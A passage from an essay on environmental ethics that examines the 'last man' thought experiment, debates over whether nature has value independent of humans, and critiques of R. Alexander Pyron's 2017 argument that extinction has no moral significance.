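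Peterson and Sandin apply the idea to the last man. Routley says almost nothing about why the man does what he does, so readers may be condemning the rage or cruelty they imagine in him. Some evidence suggests that readers do add motives. When J. Baird Callicott retold the last people story in 1979, he had them destroy all life "in bitterness". Lamb points out that Routley had deliberately given the last people respectable reasons instead. Those reasons weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, since people who clear every forest to keep themselves busy might still be arrogant or thoughtless.

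The Ethics Centre's *thought experiment the last man on earth* objects that explaining the wrong by the man's character gets things backwards. It would be odd to say that bullying is wrong because it makes the bully a bad person, when the obvious reason is that it makes someone else suffer. A defender of Hill could reply that the comparison assumes there is a victim in the forest, which is the point at issue. But the objection still raises the question of why the man's attitude is bad. A child who stamps on the ice in a puddle enjoys breaking things, and nobody thinks worse of her for it. If enjoying the destruction of a forest is a vice, that is presumably because a forest is worth more than a sheet of ice. The explanation from character would then rely on the forest's value, which it was supposed to replace.

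Hill largely accepts this in his later paper. The virtue he discusses there is a readiness to appreciate what is good, and he says that whether a virtuous person must appreciate nature depends on whether nature is good for its own sake. His earlier argument depends less on that question. It relies on the conjecture that people who value things only for their usefulness lack the natural basis of humility, though he calls this an empirical matter. He also thinks that most wrong acts are wrong for several reasons, so he never offered character as the only explanation.

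The best way to test the explanation is to remove the man from the story. Hill supposes that human beings disappear tomorrow, and says many people would think it a further misfortune if the earth then became "a lifeless, smouldering rock". Nobody acts in this story, so nobody's bad character can explain the reaction. Hill attributes much of it to concern for animals, but doubts that this explains all of it. If some of the reaction remains when the world contains only plants, then people think the loss itself is bad. But they are no longer judging an act, and the question is now much like Moore's. Including the man makes the case more vivid than Moore's, but makes it harder to tell what readers are reacting to.

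The reaction may also be just a habit. Burning down a forest nearly always harms someone, and people who have learned to condemn it may keep doing so even when a philosopher stipulates that no one is harmed. Similarly, most people would feel uneasy pointing a gun at a friend even after checking that it was empty. That unease is generally useful, but it isn't evidence that this gun is dangerous. In a related objection, Peterson and Sandin present versions of the case that differ in time, distance and motive, and argue that readers' reactions change with them. They say a good thought experiment should give the same result when only morally irrelevant details change. The date of the destruction is presumably one such detail, though motive may well be relevant.

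Another of Attfield's examples counts against the explanation from habit. He imagines that the last man can destroy all the natural resources from which people make diamonds, and judges that this would not be wrong. In a world with other people, destroying those resources would seriously harm them, just as burning a forest would. If people condemned the last man only out of habit, we would expect them to condemn him for this too. Attfield himself concludes from the example that variety in nature is not valuable in itself, since destroying the minerals would make the world less varied without being wrong. That is a problem for anyone who thinks biodiversity is valuable simply as variety, though they could answer that only the variety of living things counts.

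All these reactions come from a few philosophers, and other people may not share them. Don Mannison, an early critic of the Routleys, doubted that a survey would help, because it could show how people tend to answer but not which answer is right. This is true, but a survey could still help with step 3. Researchers could tell one group that the man is furious and another that he is kind and mistaken, and include animals in the story for only half of each group. If hardly anyone condemned a kind man in a world of plants, there would be little reaction left for non-instrumental value to explain.

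### Whether a forest can have value when nobody is left

Even if none of the rival explanations is enough and the living world does have non-instrumental value, subjectivists can still agree that the last man acts wrongly. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's who defended human chauvinism, described a case that helps to show why. If the whole human species were certain to die next Christmas Day, he thought, anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Few people would infer that paintings have mind-independent value. A simpler explanation is that people who love paintings today want them to last even when nobody can look at them, and people can care about forests in the same way.

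This is why step 6 fails as it stands. It confuses the time when a thing has value with the time when someone values it. Whether a forest in the empty world has value depends on what has to be true for it to be valuable, and Lamb discusses several proposals.

On the strictest proposal, a forest is valuable at a given time only if someone values it at that time. Mannison accepted something like this, writing that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". After the last man's death, a forest he had spared and the ashes of one he had burned would both be worth nothing. Lamb points out that a last man who protected the forest would, on this view, have acted no better than one who destroyed it. People who hold this view can still object to the suffering of animals. But they have to give up the idea that what humanity leaves behind matters, which many people consider a good reason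 to reject the proposal.

Elliot's proposal, an early form of the subjectivism he applied to trilobites, is that the forest is valuable if someone values it at any time. Readers of the story value it now, so it would be valuable in the empty world and the last man acts wrongly. But Lamb observes that if some people value wilderness for its own sake and others loathe it, a simple version of subjectivism makes it both "valuable and vile". Subjectivists usually avoid this by saying that wilderness is valuable for some people and vile for others. Destroying the forest is then wrong by the reader's standards but may be permissible by the last man's. Jill would reach the same stalemate with people who had stopped caring about wild rivers.

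The Routleys wanted value to depend less on what people happen to care about. In 1980 they argued that a world containing only plants can be a fine one, and that this requires a valuer in some possible world, but not necessarily in the plant world or in ours. They called this account "nonjective", meaning neither objective nor subjective. Under it, a forest can be valuable even if nobody ever values it. Mathews puts the idea in terms of what people would value if they existed, and reports that critics soon found it strained.

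One problem with appealing to possible valuers is that for any forest there is a possible person who would love it and another who would prefer a car park. The Routleys considered the spokesman for a local development association, who might value any state of affairs, however appalling. They answered that only certain valuers count, and that the values concerned determine which. But if a valuer counts because she responds correctly to the value of the forest, her response cannot be what makes the forest valuable. Lamb reads Routley this way, as holding that a valuable thing always has some possible valuer who appreciates it, but that the existence of such a valuer never makes it valuable. In that case the account limits what can have value but doesn't explain why the forest has any.

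Hyde suggests filling the gap by comparing value to colour. A forest could then be valuable in an empty world because suitably informed people would value it, just as grass stays green where everyone is blind. Hill holds a similar view. He says that calling something valuable implies that valuing it need not rest on ignorance, bias or bad reasoning, and perhaps also that other reasonable and informed people would tend to agree. These conditions would exclude the judgement of a developer who had never set foot in the forest, but they might not exclude that of a last man who knew a lot of botany, reasoned carefully and did not care about the forest.

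Routley eventually rejected the comparison between value and colour and preferred to compare value with shape. He also held that value judgements are true only relative to a framework, much as the length of a box depends on a frame of reference, and that no value system is uniquely correct. He denied that this made all systems equally good, because people can rank them from within the one they hold. But this view leaves him closer to Elliot than his talk of possible valuers suggests, because both can condemn the last man only from their own points of view.

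It also matters why possible people would value nature. In 1973 Routley briefly considered forbidding actions that would harm other people if they were present. The last man would then have to preserve whatever an imaginary visitor might need or enjoy. The Routleys later called this sort of proposal intrinsic value in disguise, but Lamb thinks it merely extends human chauvinism to possible people. A visitor might have no use for a swamp full of mosquitoes, so the last man could drain it. The proposal would forbid this only if the visitor valued the swamp for its own sake.

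Weber (2011), in *The Modal Last Man*, objects that bringing in possible people defeats the purpose of the story, which was to separate the trees from human concerns. He imagines a man who is the only possible person, so no other possible world contains valuers. Weber argues that if the ordinary last man acts wrongly, so does this one, and that the wrongness therefore can't depend on possible valuers. Lamb replied in a comment that he too would condemn the man, but could do so only because he was an actual person who valued the trees. Weber granted that he was insisting on "a blunt objectivism" and that anyone who considers the case is an actual person.

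Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, turns this exchange into a dilemma. If the last man is too close to human concerns, readers' opinion of him is no evidence about intrinsic value, but if he is too far from them, words like "valuable" lose their clear meaning. Weber proposes an "Ultramodal Last Man" who would avoid both problems, drawing on Routley's work in metaphysics and non-classical logic. In the earlier post he had described such a man as the only person in any world, possible or impossible. Even if a suitable logic makes this description coherent, it is doubtful that anyone's reaction to it could be strong evidence. Readers can imagine a planet after the last human death fairly well, but it is much harder for them to imagine that they themselves are impossible, so they probably judge that situation by relying on their reaction to the ordinary case.

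A realist who wants to defend step 7 therefore needs support from outside the story, but Svoboda argues that nobody could have evidence for mind-independent value. Pho and Thompson (2023), in *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, answer that his argument shows at most that people are uncertain whether nature has intrinsic value. They add that there is reason to believe some natural things would have it if anything does, and they try to justify attributing it to nature without relying on intuition or empirical evidence. Even if they fail, uncertainty gives the last man a reason to put down his axe, since he gains almost nothing by using it and may be destroying something that matters. The choice is harder for the last people, because they need the work.

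## The argument that all value is human because all valuers are human

Everyone who has ever judged the last man is human. Some people conclude that his case never gets away from human interests, whatever a philosopher removes from it, because human beings are the ones who decide what is valuable. In 1979 Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, tried to work out the argument behind this thought. They had found nobody who stated its premises openly, so they did so on their opponents' behalf. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

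1. The preferences of valuers determine what is valuable.
2. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
3. All valuers are human.
4. So human interests determine what is valuable.

If this argument is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a reef has value apart from what it does for people. The Routleys accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, but only if "determine" means "determine completely". Someone who thinks human interests are only one influence on value can still reject human chauvinism.

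The Routleys doubt that all valuers are human. Other creatures may value things, and some humans, such as newborn babies, probably do not. Callicott quotes Rolston's remark that lemurs would take "a dim view" of a theory that recognizes only human valuers, since lemurs value their own lives. Rolston admits that lemurs cannot evaluate anything self-consciously, so a critic could reserve the word "valuer" for creatures that can. The premise would then be nearly true, but only because of the critic's choice of words. The Routleys compare such definitions to a club that defends discriminatory membership by citing its own rules.

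Counting animals as valuers defeats the argument as it stands, but it does little to show that ecosystems have value of their own. A lemur needs the forest for food and shelter but shows no sign of caring about it for its own sake. If the rest of the argument worked, the interests of humans and other animals together would determine what is valuable, a view the Routleys call animal chauvinism. The forest would still have only instrumental value, though to more creatures.

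The premise about preferences also needs revising, because people can prefer what they consider less valuable. Someone may watch a bad film while believing that the documentary on another channel is better. The Routleys therefore replace preferences with the value rankings of suitable valuers, who, as in their account of the plant world, need not exist. Realists such as Rolston would reject even the revised premise. The Routleys accept it and still think the argument fails, so subjectivists can make the same objection.

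### Whether people value only what benefits them

The Routleys mainly attack the claim that valuers' interests determine their preferences. They compare it with a familiar argument that everyone is selfish: people always do what they prefer to do, their preferences always reflect self-interest, and so they always act out of self-interest. Most philosophers reject this argument because people make sacrifices for their children and for strangers, so their preferences do not always reflect self-interest. The Routleys named the parallel argument about the whole species the Group Selfishness argument, and found it curious that the same philosophers accepted it. Having as much oil, whale meat and uranium-generated electricity as possible might serve the selfish interests of people now alive, but some of those people think restraint is better. Many campaigners who oppose mining in wild country are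 not thinking only of future humans either.

People who believe that everyone is selfish usually argue that anyone who makes a sacrifice must have wanted to make it, and so got something out of it, if only satisfaction. The Routleys expected their opponents to say this about an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never expects to see. Suppose a nurse in Glasgow gives £300 a year to protect a stretch of Siberian tundra that neither she nor anyone she knows will ever visit. On this view, she is buying the pleasure of knowing that the tundra exists.

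She probably does enjoy knowing it. But suppose she hears of another charity that pockets its donors' money, lets a mining company have the land, and sends convincing photographs of untouched tundra every Christmas. The donors never find out. If she were paying only for the pleasant belief, she would have to think that these donors had got what they wanted. She would more likely think that the charity had cheated them. In *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) makes the same point against proposals to measure environmental damage by how much people dislike being aware of it. He says that a guarantee that nobody would ever learn of the damage would not cheer anyone up, and that it would be no improvement if people stopped caring. The nurse's pleasure also depends on her already caring about the tundra, since she would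 get no pleasure from hearing that someone had protected a car park.

Some donors give mainly to feel generous or to impress their friends. But the argument requires that all donors benefit in some way from what they value, and the nurse seems not to. A defender of the argument can still say that whatever she cares about is by definition one of her interests. On that definition, preserving the tundra is in her interest even if she gives up a holiday every year for it.

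The Routleys mainly object that this argument changes the meaning of "interest". In the ordinary sense, a person's interests are what benefits her. The conclusion would then be striking, because we could find out what the tundra is worth by looking only at what people gain from it, but the premise that people's interests determine their preferences would be false. In the wider sense, a person's interests include everything she cares about. The premise is then true, but the conclusion says only that what humans value determines what is valuable. The Routleys think the argument seems convincing because people slide between the two senses, or "between paradox and platitude".

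"Platitude" is too dismissive, since a realist would deny that what humans value determines what is valuable. With "interest" in the wider sense, the conclusion is a human version of subjectivism. The argument gives no new support for subjectivism, because its first premise already makes value depend on valuers. But the conclusion doesn't undermine the nurse's position, because it makes the tundra's value anthropogenic but not necessarily anthropocentric.

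### Where a chain of uses ends

People sometimes accept the argument because the only alternative seems to be a belief in values that exist independently of all valuers and that people detect by some mysterious sense, and treating value as usefulness to humans looks more sensible. The Routleys reply that this is a false choice, since people can value things for their own sake without independent values or a special sense to detect them. They also argue that usefulness to humans cannot account for all value.

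A pump is useful because it drains a field, the field because it grows wheat, and the wheat because it feeds people. The Routleys ask what kind of value, if any, feeding people has. If it is valuable only as a means to something else, the same question applies to that further thing, and unless the series stops somewhere, nothing explains why any of it is valuable. If it is valuable for its own sake, then not all value is instrumental. If it is just an outcome with no value, then calling the pump "valuable" only reports what the pump leads to, which the Routleys compare to saying that something tends to produce ferric oxide (rust).

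The chain could also form a circle, as when people eat to work and work to eat. But someone who did nothing else could reasonably wonder what the point was, and repeating those two reasons would not answer the question.

An argument that the Routleys credit to Aristotle shows that if anything has instrumental value, something has non-instrumental value. It does not show that an ecosystem does, and a person who believes that only human welfare matters for its own sake can accept every step. The Routleys answer that such a person can no longer dismiss non-instrumental value as incoherent, because if it makes sense for one thing to have it, it makes sense for many things to.

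Anyone who holds that only humans are valuable in themselves also has to explain why. The obvious way is to point to something valuable that humans have or produce. According to the Routleys, the Australian philosopher John Passmore wanted to say both that things are valuable only insofar as they serve human interests and that humans are uniquely valuable because they produce civilization. But if civilization is what makes humans valuable, its value cannot lie only in serving human interests. Passmore could have avoided the problem by saying that human welfare matters and that no further explanation is possible. The Routleys thought this would make the chauvinism too obvious. The position is consistent, but people who value ecosystems for their own sake could also say that no further explanation is possible.

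### Human questions and human answers

Callicott compares valuing with desiring to explain how value can come from people without being about them. A desire is always *for* something, whereas a person can be depressed about nothing in particular. Valuing, like desiring, has a target, which may be oneself, another person, a shovel or the atmosphere. The target need not be able to value itself, and valuing need not be conscious. Callicott's example is a philanderer who does not realize that he loves his wife until she leaves him. The nurse can similarly value the tundra during months when she never thinks about it and it gives her no pleasure.

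Williams similarly distinguishes between who asks questions about conservation and whose interests the answers refer to. The questions are human ones because, on this planet, only humans can discuss conservation and adopt policies about it. He adds that the answers must be human too, in the sense that they must rest on values people can make part of their lives. It does not follow that the policies should favour only humans. A family court judge deciding where a child will live can use only her own understanding, but she is supposed to consider the child's interests.

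The comparison with a child has limits, because Williams does not want to extend the idea of interests to trees and species. If a tree has interests, he says, a sick tree must have an interest in recovering, yet its sickness makes no claim on us, and the interests of HIV certainly make none. He suggests that concern for nature comes partly from what he calls Promethean fear, a fear of taking our relations to nature too lightly. The respect he has in mind is like sailors' respect for dangerous seas.

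Even if human fear explains the concern, that does not show that the concern is really about humans, because where a feeling comes from is a separate matter from what it is about. For example, people may be afraid of snakes because of what snakes did to their ancestors, but their fear is still about snakes.

If all value originates with humans, human tastes may influence which things have value, even when people value those things for their own sake. Callicott cites the biologist David Ehrenfeld, who points out that most threatened species are insects, not tigers or elephants, and people are more likely to loathe insects than admire them. If things are valuable only because people value them, an unpopular beetle may have very little value. Callicott proposes that people give one another reasons to value neglected things, but those reasons have to appeal to something the listeners already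 care about.

### Human features as a benchmark

The political theorist Tim Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, argues that an ethic cannot avoid using humans as a reference point, because it has to guide what people do. If it is to forbid arbitrary discrimination between species, people must be able to say which similarities between humans and other beings are relevant. They can judge this only by starting from human cases, so features of humans "remain the benchmark". On his view, if someone declared a feature of nature valuable although it had no connection with anything humans have ever valued, nobody would know how to act on the claim.

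His example of angling shows how the benchmark can favour other animals. People know from their own experience that suffering matters. Anglers used to defend their sport by saying that fish do not suffer when caught, but this defence fails if biologists show that fish do suffer.

Hayward therefore denies that the benchmark excuses human chauvinism. Someone who uses it honestly may find that consistency requires putting a vital non-human interest above a trivial human one. A human chauvinist always avoids that conclusion. He may say that humans matter more because they have language, but if apes turned out to have it too, he would look for another requirement. Hayward calls this shifting the goalposts, and admits that it is often hard to tell from an honest attempt to refine a criterion.

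The Routleys had already examined about thirty characteristics said to set humans apart, from using tools to being able to laugh at oneself. They concluded that each applies to some non-humans, leaves out some humans, or does not explain why creatures without it should count only as tools. They asked why the requirement for counting as more than a tool should be the ability to reason rather than the ability to mix concrete, which is much more conspicuous in modern society.

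Hayward says that people cannot give meaningful consideration to cases that bear "no similarity to any aspect of human cases". How much this benchmark excludes depends on how close the similarity has to be. Forests bear some similarity, since they too have histories, recover from damage and can be irreplaceable. But Hayward thinks that nobody can identify a harm to an ecosystem without referring to the interests of some species. He also raises the serious question of how anyone could tell which ecological balance is worth preserving when nature keeps upsetting balances by itself. His further objection, that spiritual and aesthetic reasons for protecting mountains are inseparable from human-centred concerns, is weaker. By Williams's distinction, an answer based on people's sense of beauty is a human answer, but it need not be that mountains benefit humans.

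The benchmark also concerns how people recognize value, which need not be what makes a thing valuable. English speakers took a unit of length from the human foot, but the length of the Danube does not depend on human feet. A subjectivist will say that value differs from length in this respect, but that claim depends on subjectivism, for which the benchmark provides no evidence.

In *Beyond Anthropocentrism*, Robin Attfield (2011) describes a movement to revive human-centred ethics after the attacks of the early 1970s. Some of its members defended a human perspective as the inevitable method of any ethics that humans devise. Others held that human good, broadly conceived, is the basis of ethics, or that considerations about non-humans add nothing to it. Hayward's argument lends support only to the claim about method. Attfield's last elm is a problem for the other claims, because it is hard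 to see what human good the last man would serve by sparing it. A defender could reply that living up to a noble ideal is part of the man's own good. But if the ideal is noble because the elm is worth sparing, the defender has stretched "human good" just as the Routleys' opponents stretched "interest".

Attfield's position is close to Hayward's. Hayward lists him among those who see concern for all living things as extending human-centred concern rather than competing with it.

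Hayward also suggested that people may have to learn to treat one another decently before they can treat other species decently. Kopnina, Washington and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropocentrism*, reply that dealing with human inequality first would delay the protection of biodiversity indefinitely. They add that human-centred motives help the environment only where people are aware of a direct benefit to themselves. These are good objections to relying on human self-interest as a strategy, but they don't affect the benchmark argument. Hayward also says that whalers and road-builders usually serve a small group rather than humanity, so blaming "human-centredness" lets them pose as defenders of everyone. Palmblad (2026), in *The Inhuman Condition*, likewise argues that environmental sacrifices made in humanity's name do not benefit humans as a species.

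### Weak anthropocentrism

The American philosopher Bryan Norton thinks that environmentalists can do without the dispute. According to *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism*, he refuses to side with either camp and distinguishes strong from weak anthropocentrism. Unlike the Stanford Encyclopedia, he defines these terms by which human preferences count. Strong anthropocentrism takes people's preferences as they are. Weak anthropocentrism also considers what they would prefer after reflection, and recognizes that nature can change their preferences for the better, as when a man visits a marsh to shoot ducks and comes home wanting to protect it.

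This view can include many benefits that markets ignore, such as wonder, scientific curiosity and moral improvement. According to Callicott, Norton believes that watching other species closely helped Thoreau live a better life. Norton also holds that human-centred and nature-centred ethics will recommend the same policies if people take a sufficiently broad and long view of human interests. Talk of intrinsic value would then only divide environmentalists and help their opponents.

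Callicott doubts that the policies would be the same. He says the biosphere would function just as well if the Devil's Hole pupfish died out. Even if the policies were the same, he thinks Norton would have the wrong reasons for them. Abraham Lincoln, he says, could have told slave-owners that hired labourers were cheaper, because employers can lay them off in slack seasons, and that freeing their slaves would be a chance to improve their own characters. These arguments might have worked, but they would have missed what was wrong with slavery. The comparison persuades only people who already think that pupfish matter for their own sake, which Norton's followers need not accept.

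Callicott also has a practical argument, which he takes from the philosopher Warwick Fox. As long as an old forest counts only as a resource, anyone who objects to felling it has to show that it is more useful standing. If people recognized its intrinsic value, here meaning non-instrumental value, a timber company would have to justify felling it. This would be a large change, but a government could also require that justification for purely human reasons, such as the risk of an irreversible mistake.

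Norton has a harder time explaining what makes a change of preferences an improvement, since a month in a casino can also change what people want. Morito reports Holbrook's objection that Norton's considered preferences, though different from felt preferences, still depend on social opinion. Norton could say that the marsh improves the duck hunter by human standards, by making him calmer or less greedy. But if Norton says that the hunter is better because the hunter now sees what is good about the marsh, then the marsh's goodness cannot consist merely in improving hunters.

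Norton rejects the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value as a leftover from Descartes's division between mind and matter. McShane answers in *Reply to Norton* that her criticism of anthropocentrism does not rely on this distinction, and that it applies to weak anthropocentrism as much as to strong. Norton also questions her premise that theories which are not human-centred have an advantage because they allow or encourage certain feelings that may motivate people to protect nature. The premise has some plausibility. If a woman said that she loved her brother, but that he mattered only because of his good influence on her, we would wonder whether she loved him, and we would have the same doubt about someone who talked about a river in this way.

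### The attack on the jungle trail

Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism*, think an emergency shows what is wrong with giving up human priority. In their example, someone walking along a jungle trail comes upon a large animal attacking a human being. The walker is an excellent shot and kills the animal. Lynch and Wells say this is plainly right, though the walker may regret the death of a magnificent creature. They also think stopping to deliberate would be a moral fault.

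Lynch and Wells argue that philosophers who reject anthropocentrism cannot consistently agree that a walker should kill a wolf to save another person. Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded deep ecology, held that all organisms have, in principle, an equal right to live, and that humans may interfere destructively with other life only to satisfy vital needs, but the walker's own vital needs are not at stake. Fox proposed giving more consideration to organisms with a greater capacity for rich experience. Lynch and Wells object that, on this view, the walker might have to let a highly intelligent wolf kill a person with a severe mental disability. They conclude that we should give humans priority simply because they are human, just as a person can explain why she helps her sister by saying "She is my sister!" without naming any quality that makes her sister worth helping.

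The objection affects Naess more than the Routleys, who did not think that the same duties apply to everything. They pictured moral obligations as nested rings. Every type of obligation applies to the intelligent, social, sentient creatures at the centre, and far fewer apply to trees and rocks at the edge. But they denied that humans always come first, and said they would give the last place in a lifeboat to a wombat that had led a decent life rather than to Adolf Hitler. Lynch and Wells reply that if Hitler deserves to drown, it is because of what he did, not because of the wombat.

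Eckersley (1998), in *Beyond Human Racism*, would also shoot the animal, but denies that this reveals prejudice. A man who can rescue only one person is not sexist if he chooses his closest friend over a woman he does not know. Emergencies show whom people are most attached to, so Eckersley looks for prejudice where people have room to choose. The term "human racism" is for cases in which people could meet both human and non-human needs but deny or conceal this. A poor family that clears wild habitat because it cannot otherwise survive is not guilty of it. A government that sacrifices an old forest for woodchips may be, if the products are trivial or could come from elsewhere.

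She also recommends ranking needs instead of beings. If humans ranked above other species, any human want would outweigh any non-human need, and a faster car would matter more than the survival of a species. Someone can put a species' survival before a recreational use of its habitat without thinking that the species is worth more than the people. Lynch and Wells did not intend such an extreme priority, as Eckersley suspects. They say that a new national park can be justified even if it seriously inconveniences people who like to drive there, because nature has aesthetic value, which calls for quiet attention and not the immediate care that people owe one another. Eckersley objects that this protects mountains and koalas better than swamps and invertebrates.

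### Telling a standpoint from a bias

Hayward and Eckersley together supply most of a usable test. We ask a person who favours the human side in a conflict for her reason, then see whether she accepts the same reason where it favours the other side. Suppose a developer says that draining a marsh does no harm because nothing of interest lives there, and an ecologist shows him two hundred species of insect. If he now says that insects don't count because they don't feel pain, we can ask whether the frogs count. He may have a principle that he is stating badly. But if he adds a new requirement after every discovery and always decides against the marsh, he is probably biased.

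Someone who openly says that humans come first because they are human passes this part of the test, since she never changes her reason. We then have to ask how much she thinks that reason justifies. Loyalty to a sister may justify saving her before a stranger, but not robbing the stranger to buy the sister a new kitchen. Sterba similarly argues that people can regard all species as equals and still sometimes prefer humans, for example in self-defence, just as people who regard all humans as equals may defend themselves. A preference for humans looks like bias when people use it to put minor wants above vital needs, or when they refuse to look for a solution that would serve both sides.

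Comparing needs is difficult when one side is an ecosystem, because it may have no needs apart from those of its members. But the demand for consistent reasons still applies. A council might preserve a medieval inn for its age and history but say that a bog ten times as old can matter only for its peat. It could defend treating them differently by saying that the inn matters because people built it. That difference would be relevant unless the council also protects a natural rock arch just because it is old.

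Advocates of nature can also fail the test. If the diver says that her reef mattered for its diversity, we can show her an equally diverse mudflat that someone is about to build on. If she feels no concern for the mudflat, diversity was probably not her reason, or at least not her only one, and she may have been mourning the reef's colours.

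## A biologist's claim that extinction has no moral significance

In November 2017, R. Alexander Pyron, a biologist at George Washington University who studies the evolution of reptiles and amphibians, openly defended in the *Washington Post* the kind of human-centred view that the Routleys had attacked. He began by describing a night in Ecuador when he found a Rio Pescado stubfoot toad, a species that biologists had thought extinct. He and his colleagues found several more and sent them to Quito, where they are now breeding in captivity. Pyron (2017) wrote in *Species die. Get over it* that the species will still die out one day, "and the world will be none the poorer for it". He held that extinction "does not carry moral significance, even when we have caused it".

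Pyron still recommended saving whatever species and habitats "can be easily rescued", keeping rivers clean and burning less fossil fuel. But he thought people should do this for the billions of humans still to come, not for "the vanishing northern river shark".

Alexandre Antonelli and Allison Perrigo of Gothenburg University wrote a public letter against the essay, and the newspaper printed a short version on 15 December. People could keep signing online, so the published counts differ. Dawn Bazely Lab's *Countering a Science Communications Failure* gives nearly 2,900 and the radio station WYPR more than 3,400. In the text reproduced in Earth Protect's *Protecting Biodiversity*, the signatories, not all of whom were scientists, describe themselves as more than 3,700 people from at least 88 countries.

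Pyron had already responded on 30 November with a statement titled "Biodiversity conservation is urgent and important, now and in the future". In a passage quoted in *Is mass extinction unimportant?* (Proyect, 2017), he admits giving in to "a temptation to sensationalize parts of my argument". Headline writers had attributed to him the claims that we don't need to save endangered species and that we should worry about biodiversity only when it helps us. He denied believing either. The biologist Jerry Coyne answered in *Biologist argues that we don't need to save endangered species* (2017) that the headlines had matched the essay. Coyne is right at least about the second claim, since Pyron had written that conservation is "for ourselves and only ourselves", as a contributor to an ecologists' mailing list noticed. The title of Pyron's statement does not settle what he believes, because someone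 can think conservation is urgent and still think that human welfare is the only reason for it.

The essay combines four arguments: extinction is natural, every species eventually dies out, diversity recovers after mass extinctions, and human benefit is the only reason for conservation. One way to test them is to replace the species with a person. If an argument would also justify indifference to a person's death, it needs a further premise about why people are different.

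### Naturalness and the rate of extinction

Pyron says that humans are part of the biosphere like every other creature, so the consequences of their actions are "just as natural". He points out that beavers also wipe out local species when they dam a stream. But in this sense murder and the breeding programme in Quito are natural too. The word applies to everything people do, so it cannot help them choose what to do. "Natural" can also mean "happening without human involvement". A patient's death from natural causes is natural in that sense, but it still matters. Most of the extinctions that Pyron wants to excuse also do involve humans.

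The ecologist Carl Safina, in *In Defense of Biodiversity*, replies that humans, unlike asteroids, can consider the consequences of what they do. This explains how people can be to blame for an extinction, but not why the extinction is bad. Someone mowing a lawn can foresee what will happen to the grass, but that doesn't make mowing it bad. An event can also be bad when nobody has done wrong, as when lightning kills a hiker.

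The signatories of the letter accepted that extinction is natural but said that its present scale is not. Biologists measure the scale in extinctions per million species-years, the equivalent of following 10,000 species for a century. Without human influence, the rate would be at most about one. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* (2025) reports estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years. It gives 18 to 26 for plants, but the ecologist Caroline Tucker, in *Of course we need to save endangered species* (2017), quotes a calculation of only about one to four for plants since 1600. The estimates are uncertain partly because biologists have studied some groups, such as mammals, much more closely than others.

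Researchers also disagree about how much of the tree of life is disappearing. According to Stanford News (2023), Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich examined 5,400 genera (groups of closely related species) of land vertebrates and found that 73 had gone extinct. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, looked at all living things and counted 102 genera lost in 500 years, most of them mammals and birds and only four of them ray-finned fishes. Species can still be going extinct at a high rate when few genera are lost, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does.

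Pyron cited a study of 16,000 sites around the world where the number of plant species had not declined overall. Tucker points out that this finding concerns local diversity. If the same few weeds spread everywhere while rare plants die out, each site can have as many species as before while the world loses species.

Still, the rate alone does not show that extinction is bad. An epidemic that multiplies the death rate by a hundred is terrible because each death is bad, not because the rate is unusual. The rate matters more directly to people who value diversity but have no attachment to particular species. Diversity falls only when species disappear faster than new ones evolve, which the signatories said is happening now.

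### Every species dies out anyway

Pyron writes that 99.9 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and that there is no such thing as an endangered species "except for all species". Safina compares this to saying there are no endangered children except for all children. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar comparison in his 1990 essay *The Golden Rule*. He was defending the Mount Graham red squirrel, which lives on a single mountain in Arizona, against people who argued that extinction is normal. Gould thought this argument made as much sense as refusing to treat a child's easily curable infection because all humans are mortal.

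The comparison refutes the argument from inevitability, because the date of a death can matter even if the death is certain. According to Gould, species of land vertebrates last for millions of years on average, so a species that dies out this century may lose a great deal of time. But that loss is not necessarily bad. Few people mind if someone knocks down a sandcastle hours before the tide would destroy it. An early death is bad for a child because she misses years of life that would have been good for her. A species can miss out in this way only if it has a good of its own, which Rolston believes it does.

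A later paper, *Macroevolutionary perspectives on Anthropocene extinction* (Pyron and Pennell, 2022), argues more carefully that some lineages may have been in decline before humans began to change the planet, and that this could affect how people should value them. A doctor with one dose of a drug might similarly give it to a patient who could live for decades rather than to one who is already dying. But she would not conclude that the dying patient's death has no significance, or that anyone may hasten it.

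### What recovers after a mass extinction

Pyron's third argument is that diversity recovers. He notes that within a few million years of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, a wide range of mammals, birds and amphibians had filled the gaps left by extinct species. Gould estimates that full recovery from the worst catastrophes takes ten million years or more. Later research also finds delays of several million years, which vary widely between extinctions.

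"Recovery" usually means that the number of species or genera in the fossil record has returned to its earlier level, though the extinct species themselves do not return. Palaeontologists can also measure the variety of body shapes, the range of ecological roles or the amount of separate evolutionary history, and these may recover at different speeds. For example, a thousand new beetle species could restore the species count on a continent that still had no large animals.

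The world's population soon passed its old level after the influenza pandemic of 1918, but that obviously did not make up for the deaths, because a headcount leaves out the particular people who died. Coyne makes the same point about species, comparing Pyron to someone who destroys half the books in a library and says that people will write new ones.

The comparison assumes that particular species matter. A person who values only diversity could accept the new books as replacements, but she would still consider ten million years of reduced diversity a very large loss, even if the total eventually recovered. It also may not recover. Past recoveries could begin once the volcanoes had stopped or the dust had settled, but Coyne remarks that humans, unlike ice sheets, may not go away.

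Pyron also calls extinction the engine of evolution. Safina answers that new species come from lineages that survive, and compares the tropics with regions that ice sheets repeatedly scraped clean. A couple of acres in the Amazon may have 300 tree species, compared with a dozen or fewer in eastern North America. Gould is more willing to grant that mass extinctions make room for new forms. Even if Pyron were right, it would not follow that people should cause extinctions.

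Pyron's example from Florida has a related problem. About 140 introduced reptile species now breed in the south of the state, so the Everglades could lose all of its roughly 50 native reptiles and still have 90 more species than before. Pyron calls this "a biodiversity bounty". In *Making the Case ― Again ― for Saving Imperiled Species*, the ecologist David Steen (2018) replies that conservationists are trying to preserve native ecosystems and their distinctive species, not to get the highest species count in each area. The introduced reptiles also already existed elsewhere, so if any of the lost natives lived only in Florida, the world would have fewer species.

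### Only human benefit gives a reason to conserve

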